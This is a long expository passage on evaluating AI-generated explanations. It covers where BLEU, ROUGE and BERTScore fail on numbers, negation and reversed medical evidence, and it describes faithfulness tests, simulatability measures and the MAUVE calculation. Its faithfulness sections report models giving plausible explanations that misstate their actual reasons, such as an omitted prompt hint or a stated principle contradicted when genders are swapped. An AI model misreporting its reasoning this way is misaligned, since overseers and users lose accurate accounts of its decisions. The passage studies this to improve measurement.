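The formula for s counts a drop of 0.05 as small for every metric, which isn't always fair. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) discusses researchers who distrusted BERTScore because it gave a nonsensical output 0.74. The paper argues that this score means little by itself, because BERTScore's values typically lie in a narrow range.

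Differences between scores also depend on how mismatched texts score. If mismatched texts score 0.63, as they did for the English propaganda explanations in ProBel, a fall from 1 to 0.96 covers 11% of the distance from 1 to that score. If they scored 0.85, the same fall would cover 27%. A metric with a narrow range could score every wrong text below every correct one and still look lenient by the formula.

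A paraphrase is a better baseline because the same metric scores it on the same scale. In the guitar example, changing "cannot" to "can" lowered ROUGE-L by 0.08, while giving the same reason in other words lowered it by 0.88. Rescaling cannot fix this because the wrong sentence would still score higher than the correct one. BERTScore handles paraphrases better. Sai and colleagues found that its scores, like their annotators' scores, barely dropped for alternative correct references.

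### Numbers in financial sentences

In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests for numbers. They collected 9,227 sentences containing numbers from social media, financial news and company filings, then changed one number at a time. Some changes were random increases or decreases, and others followed seven rules, such as moving a date, adding a decimal place or multiplying by ten. A language model removed implausible results, and people who inspected 50 of its decisions agreed with 95% of them.

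The researchers ran two kinds of comparison with BERTScore. The easier one compares a sentence with two altered copies, one with the closest number and one with the most distant, and BERTScore should be higher for the closest. The harder one uses two different sentences, each paired with an altered copy, and the pair with the smaller numerical change should score higher. Guessing would be right about half the time in both.

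| Comparison | Random shifts | Rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same sentence | 92% | 83% |
| Pairs from different sentences | 67% | 48% |

A version of BERT further trained on financial text scored 49% in the hardest case, so the extra training made almost no difference.

BERTScore does respond to numbers, despite the 48% and 49%. Within one sentence, it usually ranks a slightly wrong number above a very wrong one. Its scores are less reliable for comparing errors across different sentences, and one likely cause is that it averages over tokens. If a wrong number matches its counterpart at a cosine of 0.7 and every other token matches perfectly, a sentence of 6 tokens scores 0.95 and one of 30 tokens scores 0.99, whatever the size of the error. The test is also harsh in places. Its measure of numerical distance leaves out units, so the rule that rewrites "1 week" as "7 days"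 seems to count as a change of six, although the meaning is the same.

A developer who discards every explanation below some threshold is comparing scores across items. A BERTScore threshold would not reliably catch the explanations with the most inaccurate numbers.

Huang and colleagues use three short sentences to trace the problem to how BERTScore handles numbers. "Revenue increased by 4%" is much closer in meaning to "Revenue increased by 3.56%" than to "Revenue increased by 40%", but BERTScore gives the first pair 0.9639 and the second 0.9764. The tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", and some of these pieces have no good match in the other sentence. Greedy matching pairs "4" with "40", which are one token each, at a high similarity.

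The paper attributes that similarity to the shared digit. A simpler explanation is that both tokens are numbers in the same position in otherwise identical sentences. Any sensible matching rule would pair them, so only replacing the greedy matching would probably not help. The embeddings would have to reflect how far apart two quantities are.

Changing a number to a wrong one can even raise the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives an example in which changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" increased BERTScore by 0.28%. The example came from an automatic search for edits that the metric scores wrongly, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

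### Medical conclusions from reversed evidence

Edited copies are artificial errors, because systems more often write a fluent new text that is false. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested BERTScore on such texts in *MedMeta*. They used 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Seven language models read the abstracts of the earlier studies and wrote the overall conclusion. In a second condition, the researchers first reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All the models accepted the reversed claims and wrote coherent, false conclusions.

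The table compares both sets with the published conclusions for five of the models. The last two columns give the average rating from three LLM judges, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Model | BERTScore, correct evidence | BERTScore, reversed evidence | Judges, correct | Judges, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
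| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

Gemini's fall of 0.010 is smaller than the standard error of either score. Five of the seven models scored slightly higher with reversed evidence, and the average is 0.841 with correct evidence and 0.843 with reversed. BERTScore's narrow range can't explain this result. Rescaling the scores would enlarge a small difference, but the average difference here is close to zero and slightly favors reversed evidence.

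A likely reason is that a conclusion that a drug reduces deaths and a conclusion that it does not must both name the drug, the patients and the outcome. Because the models wrote freely, the two conclusions can differ in both wording and meaning, so the experiment isolates the error less well than a test with edited copies would. However, it is closer to what evaluators see in practice. The judges' ratings also need some caution, because the comparison with human experts covered only conclusions that the models wrote from correct evidence or from memory. But the reversed conclusions are false by design, and small errors in judging cannot explain a drop of about 1.4 points or more for every model.

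### Where the scores do fall

Other tests have found metrics whose scores change a lot when the meaning changes. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, edited human translations and summaries in six Indian languages. Unlike most such studies, theirs has a careful paraphrase control. A language model reworded the summaries, and they kept a paraphrase only if two native speakers approved it.

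In Tamil and Telugu, negating a verb clearly lowered ROUGE, BERTScore and COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations. In Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Gujarati, the same edit had little effect on any of the three. Paraphrases and synonyms barely changed COMET, so in Tamil and Telugu it was more sensitive to a change in meaning than to a change in wording, as a valid score should be.

Negation reverses a statement's meaning in every language, so a metric that responded to the change in meaning should have fallen by similar amounts in all six. Tamil and Telugu, which belong to a different language family from the other four, often express negation through the form of the verb, whereas Hindi usually adds a separate word. If this difference explains the uneven results, the metrics were responding to how much of the text the negation changed. Kulkarni and colleagues don't test this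 explanation.

The effect of an edit also depended on the task. Shuffling nearby words lowered translation scores the most. For summaries, COMET scores fell most when a key sentence was removed, ROUGE scores when an off-topic sentence was added, and BERTScore when words were misspelled. Of these edits, only removing or adding a sentence changes what a summary tells its reader.

Logical formulas allow a more exact comparison because each symbol has a defined meaning. In *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) edited 1,689 formulas that express English sentences in first-order logic, a notation with symbols for "all", "some", "not", "and" and "or". They scored each edited formula against the original with general text metrics and two specialised ones. Logical equivalence compares when the two formulas are true, and Smatch++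 compares their structure as graphs. An unedited formula would score 1.

| Edit | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR | BERTScore | Logical equivalence | Smatch++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "all" and "some" | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Add or remove "not" | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Swap "and" and "or" | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Delete the logical symbols | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
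| Replace the words with letters | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

At first sight, BLEU appears to be the better detector. It is more sensitive than either specialised metric to the last two edits, which change most of the text, and it falls by 0.32 when a negation changes, compared with 0.04 for BERTScore.

The last row puts that in doubt. Renaming, which replaces "aware that caffeine is a drug" with a letter, removes the subject matter but keeps the logic, and it lowers BLEU by 0.75. Changing a negation lowers BLEU by 43% as much. BERTScore falls by 0.04 for a changed negation and 0.10 for renaming, a ratio of 40%. Relative to renaming, the two metrics are therefore about equally sensitive to negation. Only the specialised metrics penalize a changed negation more than a change of vocabulary.

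Thatikonda and colleagues therefore describe BLEU as oversensitive to the text. When they used the six metrics to rank formulas written by GPT-4o, BERTScore's ranking was the closest to an LLM judge's, even though its scores fell only slightly in the table.

Changing one word also lowers BLEU and ROUGE-L less in longer explanations, which current models tend to write. Changing one word of the 12-word guitar explanation left a BLEU of 0.77, but changing one word near the middle of a 100-word explanation leaves 0.97. ROUGE-L is 0.92 for the shorter explanation and 0.99 for the longer one. If the changed word was "cannot", the longer explanation may be just as wrong as the shorter one, but its score is almost perfect.

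Training on examples of negation can reduce the problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) presents NegBLEURT, a version of BLEURT trained this way. In a test built by other researchers, it separated negated sentences from intact ones far better than BLEURT did, and it stayed sensitive to missing and repeated words. Neither version was sensitive to swapped words, but Sai and colleagues found that BLEURT does penalize jumbled word order. The edits differ, and perhaps BLEURT responds to the broken grammar that heavy jumbling produces. Exchanging the clauses around "because" leaves the grammar intact, so it is probably closer to the word swaps that BLEURT missed.

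### What carries over to explanations

Few of the texts in these studies are explanations, but the metrics use the same formulas for any text. An explanation also tends to depend on the details these edits change, such as the "cannot" in the guitar example. An explanation of a refused loan can become false if the income figure is changed, and so can an explanation of a fault if it swaps which part damaged the other.

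Failure on these tests is a better guide to how a metric will perform on real explanations than success is. An edited copy of the reference is the easiest case for a metric, because only the error can lower the score. If the error lowers the score only slightly, the much larger effect of wording differences between correct explanations will usually hide it. A large drop is weaker evidence that the metric works, because a correct explanation worded differently from the reference might score just as low.

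That limitation affects a large test on explanations themselves. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) used six collections of step-by-step reasoning, including solutions to mathematics problems and explanations of commonsense answers. One explanation says that water beads form on cold surfaces because water vapour condenses there. The researchers edited half of the explanations, each by one of 12 rules, including negating a step, removing a step, reordering steps, replacing a name, and changing a number or an arithmetic operation.

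They measured success with Somers' D, which is the probability that a randomly picked intact explanation scores higher than a randomly picked edited one, minus the probability that it scores lower. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that is no better than chance gets 0.

With the human explanation as the reference, ROUGE and BERTScore were among the best of the existing metrics. ROUGE did consistently well on negated, missing and reordered steps, and worse on changed arithmetic operations, where a single symbol differs. But this set-up compares each intact explanation with itself, so the intact version automatically gets the highest possible score, and any edit that lowers the score, however slightly, counts towards success. A harmless paraphrase would lower it too, and the study describes no control for this. The high values therefore show that the metrics can distinguish a copy from an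 altered copy, but they are weak evidence that the metrics can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

Golovneva and colleagues also ran the metrics without the human explanation, comparing each candidate with the question and its context instead. This meant that no text was compared with itself, and the metrics did much worse. Even for the type of edit each metric detected best, D ranged across the six collections from 0.12 to 0.46 for BERTScore and from 0.11 to 0.37 for ROUGE-L. Ignoring ties, a D of 0.46 means picking the intact explanation 73% of the time, and 0.12 means 56%. This task is harder than the one these metrics were built for, so the results don't establish how well they would do with a proper reference.

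Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers had experts mark the mistakes in explanations that GPT-3 had written, and again scored these explanations against the question and context. ROUGE-L's strongest association with any type of mistake was 0.56 on e-SNLI items and −0.48 on a set of stories about everyday activities. Because its relation to mistakes changes direction between datasets, ROUGE-L can't serve as a general error detector.

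A fairer test would score a second person's correct explanation and a meaning-reversed copy of the reference against that reference, then count how often the correct explanation scores higher. e-SNLI already has several human explanations for each test item that could be used for this. The published figures suggest that BLEU would almost always give the reversed copy the higher score. Human explanations in e-SNLI score about 22.5 against each other, while the guitar explanation with one word changed scores 77 against the original.

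## Faithfulness and helpfulness to the reader

Even a metric that handled every paraphrase and negation correctly would only compare two texts. Faithfulness depends on how the system reached its answer, and helpfulness depends on who is reading. Neither text contains that information, so researchers have to get it some other way.

### One sentence, two reasons

The explanation "A dog cannot run and sleep at the same time" is faithful if the system compared the two activities and unfaithful if it reacted to the word "sleeping", but its score is the same either way. Any score calculated only from the candidate and the reference has this limitation. Better embeddings, more references or more training on human ratings would not remove it, because the explanation has the same wording in both cases.

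The reference explains why a person would give the correct answer, so it is a worse guide when the system gives a different one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, describe an item with the correct label A and a system that answers B. The annotator explained A, so the system gets a higher BLEU for defending A than for defending its own answer. For example, a system might call the dog pair neutral because the dog could have fallen asleep after the race. Giving that reason would score lower than repeating the reference sentence about running and sleeping, which contradicts the system's label. A system with 80% accuracy has this problem on one item in five.

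Similarity to human explanations might still correlate with faithfulness if systems mostly reason as people do, because an explanation that gives the human reason will then usually be the true one. But a similarity score can't show whether a system reasons this way, and when it doesn't, the wrong explanation scores higher. For example, if a system relies on the word "sleeping", an explanation that names the word scores close to zero, while one that gives the human reason scores well.

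There is also some evidence that agreeing on an answer doesn't mean sharing the reasons for it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were consistently better for predicting what it would do on similar inputs, even when the other model was stronger. A human reference explanation also comes from someone else who gave the same answer.

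### Explanations written without the image

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), a master's thesis, came close to testing this argument experimentally. It used e-UG, one of the four systems compared in *e-ViL*. One part of e-UG processes an image and a question and chooses an answer. A second part, a language model, writes the explanation from the question text, the answer text, and the first part's internal representation of the image and question.

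Ambsdorf retrained the system with some of these inputs removed. In one variant, the writing part received only the text of the question and answer, so nothing from the image or the answering part's computation could reach the explanation.

| Inputs to the writing part | e-SNLI-VE: METEOR | BERTScore | VQA-X: METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 19.24 | 81.56 | 20.56 | 86.37 |
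| Internal representation only | 19.39 | 81.61 | 20.66 | 85.95 |
| Question and answer text only | 19.15 | 81.19 | 21.63 | 86.61 |
| Answer text only | 8.75 | 75.02 | 17.97 | 83.43 |

Removing the image barely lowered the scores on e-SNLI-VE and slightly raised them on VQA-X. The increase may be due to chance, since Ambsdorf's reproduction of the full system scored 1.5 METEOR points below the published figure on VQA-X.

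The full system and the variant without the image did produce different explanations. For the hypothesis that a person is at a diner ordering an omelette, the full system wrote that a person cannot ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The variant wrote that nobody can be in a diner and in a restaurant at once. The restaurant is invented and the reason is absurd, but the sentence has the form that e-SNLI's annotators often use for contradictions. In another example, the variant placed a waiting crowd in a park. Ambsdorf reports that this variant added content with no basis in the image or the question, and that METEOR and BERTScore did not reflect it. That observation comes from a preliminary look at examples, without a count or ratings from other people, but the near-equal scores don't depend on it.

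On VQA-X, even the variant that received only the answer reached 87% of the full system's METEOR score. The dataset has 3,129 possible answers, and an answer such as "snowboarding" already suggests most of the explanation. The three labels of e-SNLI-VE suggest much less, and on that dataset the answer-only variant's METEOR score was less than half the full system's.

Ambsdorf also measured faithfulness by comparing which words of the question influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation. These results allow a small test of the reply that similarity tracks faithfulness in practice. Across the five variants that received the question in some form, the correlation between METEOR and this measure, calculated from the published figures, is 0.73 on e-SNLI-VE and −0.33 on VQA-X. Five variants are too few for either correlation to be statistically significant, but the opposite signs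 give the reply little support. The faithfulness measure also has problems, since it ranks the variant without the image second of the five on VQA-X and was almost unrelated to the two other faithfulness measures in the thesis.

### Changing the input

One can test faithfulness more directly by changing the input and checking whether the explanation accounts for the changed answer. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that gives different heart disease assessments for two patients whose profiles differ only in age. Age must have made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

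Another version adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation is unfaithful. CC-SHAP leaves the input unchanged. It estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of estimates on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the closest match.

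The hint test can find a failure only when the hint changes the answer. A model that ignores hints passes whatever its explanations are like, so a high pass rate may reflect resistance to hints rather than faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues expect such tests to find fewer failures as models improve. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and that removing a comma can be enough to change an answer. A tester may therefore be wrong about why an answer changed, unless repeated runs and harmless edits leave the answer the same.

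*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* used the hint test and CC-SHAP to measure faithfulness separately from quality. The study covered six models and their quantized versions, which store numbers at lower precision to save memory. On average, quantization lowered automatic measures of quality by up to 4.4% and faithfulness by up to 3.9%. Ratings of trustworthiness and coherence from 48 participants fell by up to 8.5%.

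The results for individual models don't follow the pattern in these averages, which might suggest that quality and faithfulness decline together. The table shows three of the most extreme cases on e-SNLI, with values before and after quantization. BARTScore measures similarity to the human explanations, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | BARTScore | Passed hint test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
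| Qwen2.5-32B, 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | −7.68 → −10.50 | 93.0% → 93.8% | 0.835 → 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit (GPTQ) | −6.52 → −6.59 | 90.0% → 41.8% | 0.819 → 0.895 |
| Llama3-70B, 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | −6.58 → −6.62 | 87.0% → 83.4% | 0.741 → 0.278 |

The 32B model's explanations became much less similar to the human ones, but its results did not worsen on either faithfulness test. The 14B model's pass rate on the hint test fell by more than half, and Llama's CC-SHAP score fell by almost two thirds, while BARTScore hardly changed. Rank correlations can be calculated from the published figures for all 28 quantized versions. The correlation between the change in BARTScore and the change in the hint test's pass rate is about 0.3, which is not statistically significant, and the correlation between the change in BARTScore and the change in CC-SHAP is 0.02.

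The 14B model also shows that the two faithfulness tests can disagree, since its CC-SHAP score rose as its pass rate fell sharply. The pass rate measures how often explanations mention an added hint, while CC-SHAP measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input.

BARTScore also did not reflect a drop in people's ratings. One quantized version of Qwen2.5-72B had the same BARTScore and pass rate as the original, but its average trustworthiness rating was 2.92 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for the original. The ratings come from a sample of only 30 items, so part of that difference may be due to chance.

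The researchers suggest that small numerical errors can change a model's wording but usually leave the decision behind it unchanged, because the model chooses each word from a large vocabulary and the decision from only a few labels. They have not tested this hypothesis.

### Predicting the system's answer

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps an observer predict what the system will answer, a property called simulatability. In the simplest version, the observer predicts the system's answer to an item without the explanation, then again with it. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's benefit.

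An explanation can give the answer away. "A dog cannot run and sleep at the same time" suggests "contradiction" even to an observer who hasn't seen the premise or the hypothesis. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations give away the label about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% on CoS-E. They don't regard this as a fault in an explanation, but it means that an observer's correct prediction is weak evidence that the rest of the content was informative.

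Their correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), first checks whether the observer can predict the system's answer from the explanation alone. This divides the explanations into those that leak the answer and those that don't. LAS is the average of the two groups' gains, with equal weight for each group:

LAS = ½ × (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

In this invented example, an observer predicts a system's answers to 20 items.

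| Group | Items | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Non-leaking | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1/4 = −0.25 |

Without correcting for leakage, the gain is (17 − 10)/20 = 0.35. With the correction, LAS is (0.50 − 0.25)/2 = 0.125. The explanations look helpful overall because most of them give away the answer. The others slightly reduce the observer's accuracy.

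Equal weighting makes the score sensitive to a small group. If 97% of explanations leak, the roughly 30 in every 1,000 that don't leak determine half the score. Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer so they could score many explanations and compared it with people in two experiments.

Another limitation of LAS is that it can reward an explanation that misstates the system's reason. When the system that reacts to "sleeping" gives its sentence about running and sleeping, the sentence helps an observer predict "contradiction" for that item, even though the reason is wrong. To expose the error, the observer has to predict the system's answers to related items. Suppose the system answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", and "neutral" otherwise.

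| Premise and hypothesis | System's answer | Prediction from "A dog cannot run and sleep at the same time" | Prediction from "The second sentence contains the word 'sleeping'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog naps on a sofa. / The dog is sleeping. | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
| A dog runs on a track. / The dog is taking a nap. | neutral | contradiction | not contradiction |
| A cat runs on a track. / The cat is sleeping. | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |

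The plausible explanation leads to one correct prediction out of three, while the faithful one leads to three. It is also less of a problem if an explanation gives away the original label, because the related items can have different answers.

### Plausible explanations that don't predict

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, because it contains bacon and people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it was not hard to find.

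For each explanation, the researchers had language models write related questions. People then used the explanation to infer how the model being explained would answer each question, or judged that the explanation didn't give them enough to tell. Precision is the share of these inferences that matched the model's actual answers. It ranged from 77% to 84% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. When the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect explanations that are clearly wrong about the model.

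Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations' plausibility, judged by factual correctness and logical coherence. Each question had four explanations, because the two models each explained their answer once before giving it and once after. Within a question, the average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012 (Pearson) and 0.021 (Spearman). Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noise in those ratings can't explain a figure so close to zero. Noise in the precision scores is harder to rule out, because the researchers generated ten new questions per explanation and people could use the explanation to answer only about six of them. Each precision score is therefore a rough estimate, which could hide a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

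A metric that reproduced these plausibility ratings perfectly would have the same 0.02 correlation with precision as the ratings do. The bell-curve calculation used earlier implies that such a metric would identify the more predictive of two explanations about 51% of the time. BERTScore correlated with human ratings at only 0.29 in *e-ViL*, and even a perfect correlation would not make it a test of faithfulness.

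Precision alone doesn't show how much an explanation adds, because a reader might have predicted most of the answers without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore compare accuracy with and without the explanation, and divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 0.30. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used 7,000 pairs of similar items, such as two patients or two employees. Most pairs came from real records and differed in at most two details. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions.

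Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with normalized gains from 0.11 to 0.37. The explanations therefore carry information about how the models decide, so faithfulness is worth measuring even though it is imperfect. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. A person could easily have given the same reason, so the explanation might closely resemble a human reference and still mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's choices.

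Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the details that matter most to the task. Hiding a social bias does not seem to be the main cause of the misleading explanations. In income predictions, for example, an explanation was about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the person's education changed between the two items as when it didn't. For sex, race and age, the ratio was close to 1. The gains show that the information is in the text, but not that people can use it as well as the language models that served as predictors.

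### Whether readers answer better

Helpfulness also includes what a reader learns about the subject. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured this alongside BERTScore in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* Five crowd workers answered each question, read an explanation from one of three language models, and answered again. An explanation counted as useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, and as not useful if the majority answer was wrong after reading. If the majority answer was right both times, the explanation counted as "unsure", because the workers might not have needed it.

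| Questions | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes or no, several facts needed) | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| OBQA (multiple choice) | 15% | 55% | 30% |

BERTScore, computed against the human explanations, was almost unrelated to these categories. The correlation ratio, which is 0 if the average score is the same in every category and 1 if the category completely determines the score, was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OBQA. Squaring these values shows that differences between categories account for only about 0.2% and 0.3% of the variation in BERTScore.

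Model explanations that more closely resembled the human references weren't more helpful. Bad references are an unlikely cause, at least on StrategyQA. In a further experiment there, workers used the explanation of one question to answer related questions, and human explanations improved their answers more than any model's did.

The categories also depend partly on what the workers already knew. The same explanation counts as useful if they didn't know the facts and as "unsure" if they did. A score based only on the text can't account for this, so even an excellent metric might correlate only modestly with usefulness.

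GEN-U, developed by Joshi and colleagues, did better. It uses a language model in place of a human reader and checks the model's answers to related questions with and without the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, its association with usefulness on StrategyQA was 0.227, compared with 0.035 for the correctness of the system's own answer. These figures aren't directly comparable with BERTScore's 0.041, which is a different statistic. The researchers consider 0.227 low. When they trained a model to increase GEN-U, the share of useful explanations rose from 15% to 17% and the share of not useful ones fell from 44% to 40%, but the accuracy of the model's own answers dropped by two percentage points.

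An explanation can lead readers to the right answer even if it states something false. One explanation dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance, a cultural movement of the 1920s, to the late 1600s. It still counted as useful because it led readers to conclude correctly that Al Capone could have read works from the movement. Anyone who measures helpfulness this way also needs to check the facts in the explanations.

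Some human references offer little help. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) had people judge two collections of human explanations for commonsense questions. The judges found that 93% of the explanations in ECQA added information that could help answer the question, but only 12% of those in CoS-E did. A high similarity score on CoS-E therefore usually means that a system's explanation resembles one that tells the reader nothing useful.

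## What MAUVE adds by comparing whole collections of text

A system might explain every contradiction by writing that a person cannot do both things at once. BLEU and BERTScore compare each explanation with its own reference, so many of these explanations could get a reasonable score. MAUVE compares all of the system's texts with a collection of human texts, so repetition across them can lower the system's score.

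Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE to measure how closely a system's texts resemble human texts overall in open-ended generation, where a language model continues a short opening, such as the first lines of a story, and no single continuation is correct. They distinguish two ways a system can fall short. It can write text that people would not write, such as a paragraph that keeps repeating itself. It can also miss some of the variety in human writing, for example by always writing the same sentence, even an excellent one that people would write.

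### From two collections to one number

The calculation has five steps.

1. A language model, GPT-2 Large by default, reads every human and machine text. Unlike BERTScore, MAUVE keeps only one embedding per text, that of the last token.
2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the human and machine texts together into k groups with similar embeddings. The standard setting is 500 clusters for 5,000 texts of each kind.
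3. Counting the texts in each cluster gives two lists of shares, P for the human texts and Q for the machine texts.
4. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the two lists form a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far each list is from the mixture. For P it is KL(P‖R) = Σ P(j) ln[P(j) / R(j)], summed over the clusters j, and the formula for Q is the same with Q in place of P.
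5. Each λ gives one point, with coordinates e^(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and e^(−c·KL(P‖R)), where c is a scaling constant. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

KL(Q‖R) measures the first error and is large when many machine texts fall in clusters with few human texts. KL(P‖R) measures the second and is large when the system rarely produces something that people often write. Both use the mixture R because KL(P‖Q) would be infinite whenever a cluster contained human texts but no machine texts.

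For a small example, suppose annotators explain contradictions in two ways, equally often. Half of their explanations say that the two activities exclude each other, and half cite a fact about the world, such as that race tracks are not usually in yards. A system explains 90% of items in the first way. If the clusters happen to separate the two kinds, then P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), and the equal mixture (λ = 0.5) is R = (0.7, 0.3). The divergences are

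KL(P‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

KL(Q‖R) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

With c = 5, the value Pillutla and colleagues recommend, the coordinates are e^(−0.58) ≈ 0.56 and e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.65. Repeating this for other values of λ gives the rest of the curve, and the area under it is about 0.67. A system that explained every item in the first way would get about 0.28, and one that used both ways equally often would get 1. Changing c changes these values but not the order of the systems. With c = 1, the same point would be at (0.89, 0.92).

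MAUVE gives the same score if P and Q are swapped, so a score of 0.28 could mean that the system never writes half of what people write, or that half of what it writes is unlike anything people write. To tell which, a developer has to look at the two divergences separately or read texts from the clusters where the shares differ most.

### Agreement with human judgments

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on web pages. They gave four sizes of GPT-2 the first 35 tokens of a page and had each model continue it in two ways. Ancestral sampling picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities, while nucleus sampling first discards the least likely tokens. This gave eight settings, and human continuations made a ninth. For each of the 36 pairs of settings, the researchers collected 90 ratings of which continuation was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. They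 used a statistical model to turn these ratings into one score per setting.

A longer follow-up paper, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, lists the scores for human-likeness beside MAUVE.

| GPT-2 size | Sampling | Raters' score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ancestral | −27.5 | 0.655 |
| Small | Nucleus | −15.8 | 0.906 |
| Medium | Ancestral | −30.8 | 0.446 |
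| Medium | Nucleus | −3.4 | 0.936 |
| Large | Ancestral | −6.9 | 0.878 |
| Large | Nucleus | 12.6 | 0.952 |
| XL | Ancestral | 9.0 | 0.908 |
| XL | Nucleus | 15.7 | 0.955 |
| Human text | – | 47.3 | – |

MAUVE and the raters order 26 of the 28 pairs of machine settings the same way. In the other two pairs, the raters preferred the larger model with ancestral sampling (XL over Medium, and Large over Small), while MAUVE is higher for the smaller model with nucleus sampling. MAUVE therefore seems to depend more on the sampling method than the raters' preferences did.

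The two papers report different correlations from the same ratings. The next table gives the Spearman correlations across the eight settings. The last column shows those for a rival measure based on perplexity, which compares how predictable the machine and human texts are to GPT-2.

| Judgment | MAUVE, 2021 | MAUVE, 2023 | Perplexity, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.952 | 0.857 | 0.810 |
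| Interesting | 0.810 | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| Sensible | 0.857 | 0.762 | 0.738 |

The later figures are lower because they are worst cases. MAUVE varies a little from run to run, so Pillutla and colleagues moved each setting's average score up or down by one standard deviation and reported the lowest correlation that any combination produced. The 2023 version also adds half a text to every cluster count to avoid empty clusters, but this didn't change the ranking. The ordinary correlation calculated from the 2023 scores is still 0.952 for human-likeness. It falls to 0.857 in the worst case because two pairs of settings have nearly equal MAUVE scores: Small with nucleus sampling and XL with ancestral sampling (0.906 and 0.908), and the two best settings (0.952 and 0.955).

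Both versions support the claim that MAUVE can rank these eight settings roughly as people do. The evidence that it does so better than perplexity is weaker. With eight items, a rank correlation can only change in steps of about 0.024, and MAUVE's lead for sensible text in the 2023 figures is one step.

The ratings also show that a system can have a high MAUVE even when readers find its text less human-like than text written by people. On the raters' scale, human text is 31.6 points above the best machine setting. That setting is 19.1 points above Medium with nucleus sampling, whose MAUVE is only 0.019 lower. The best setting's MAUVE is already so close to the maximum that there is little room for a higher score to show how much better the human text is.

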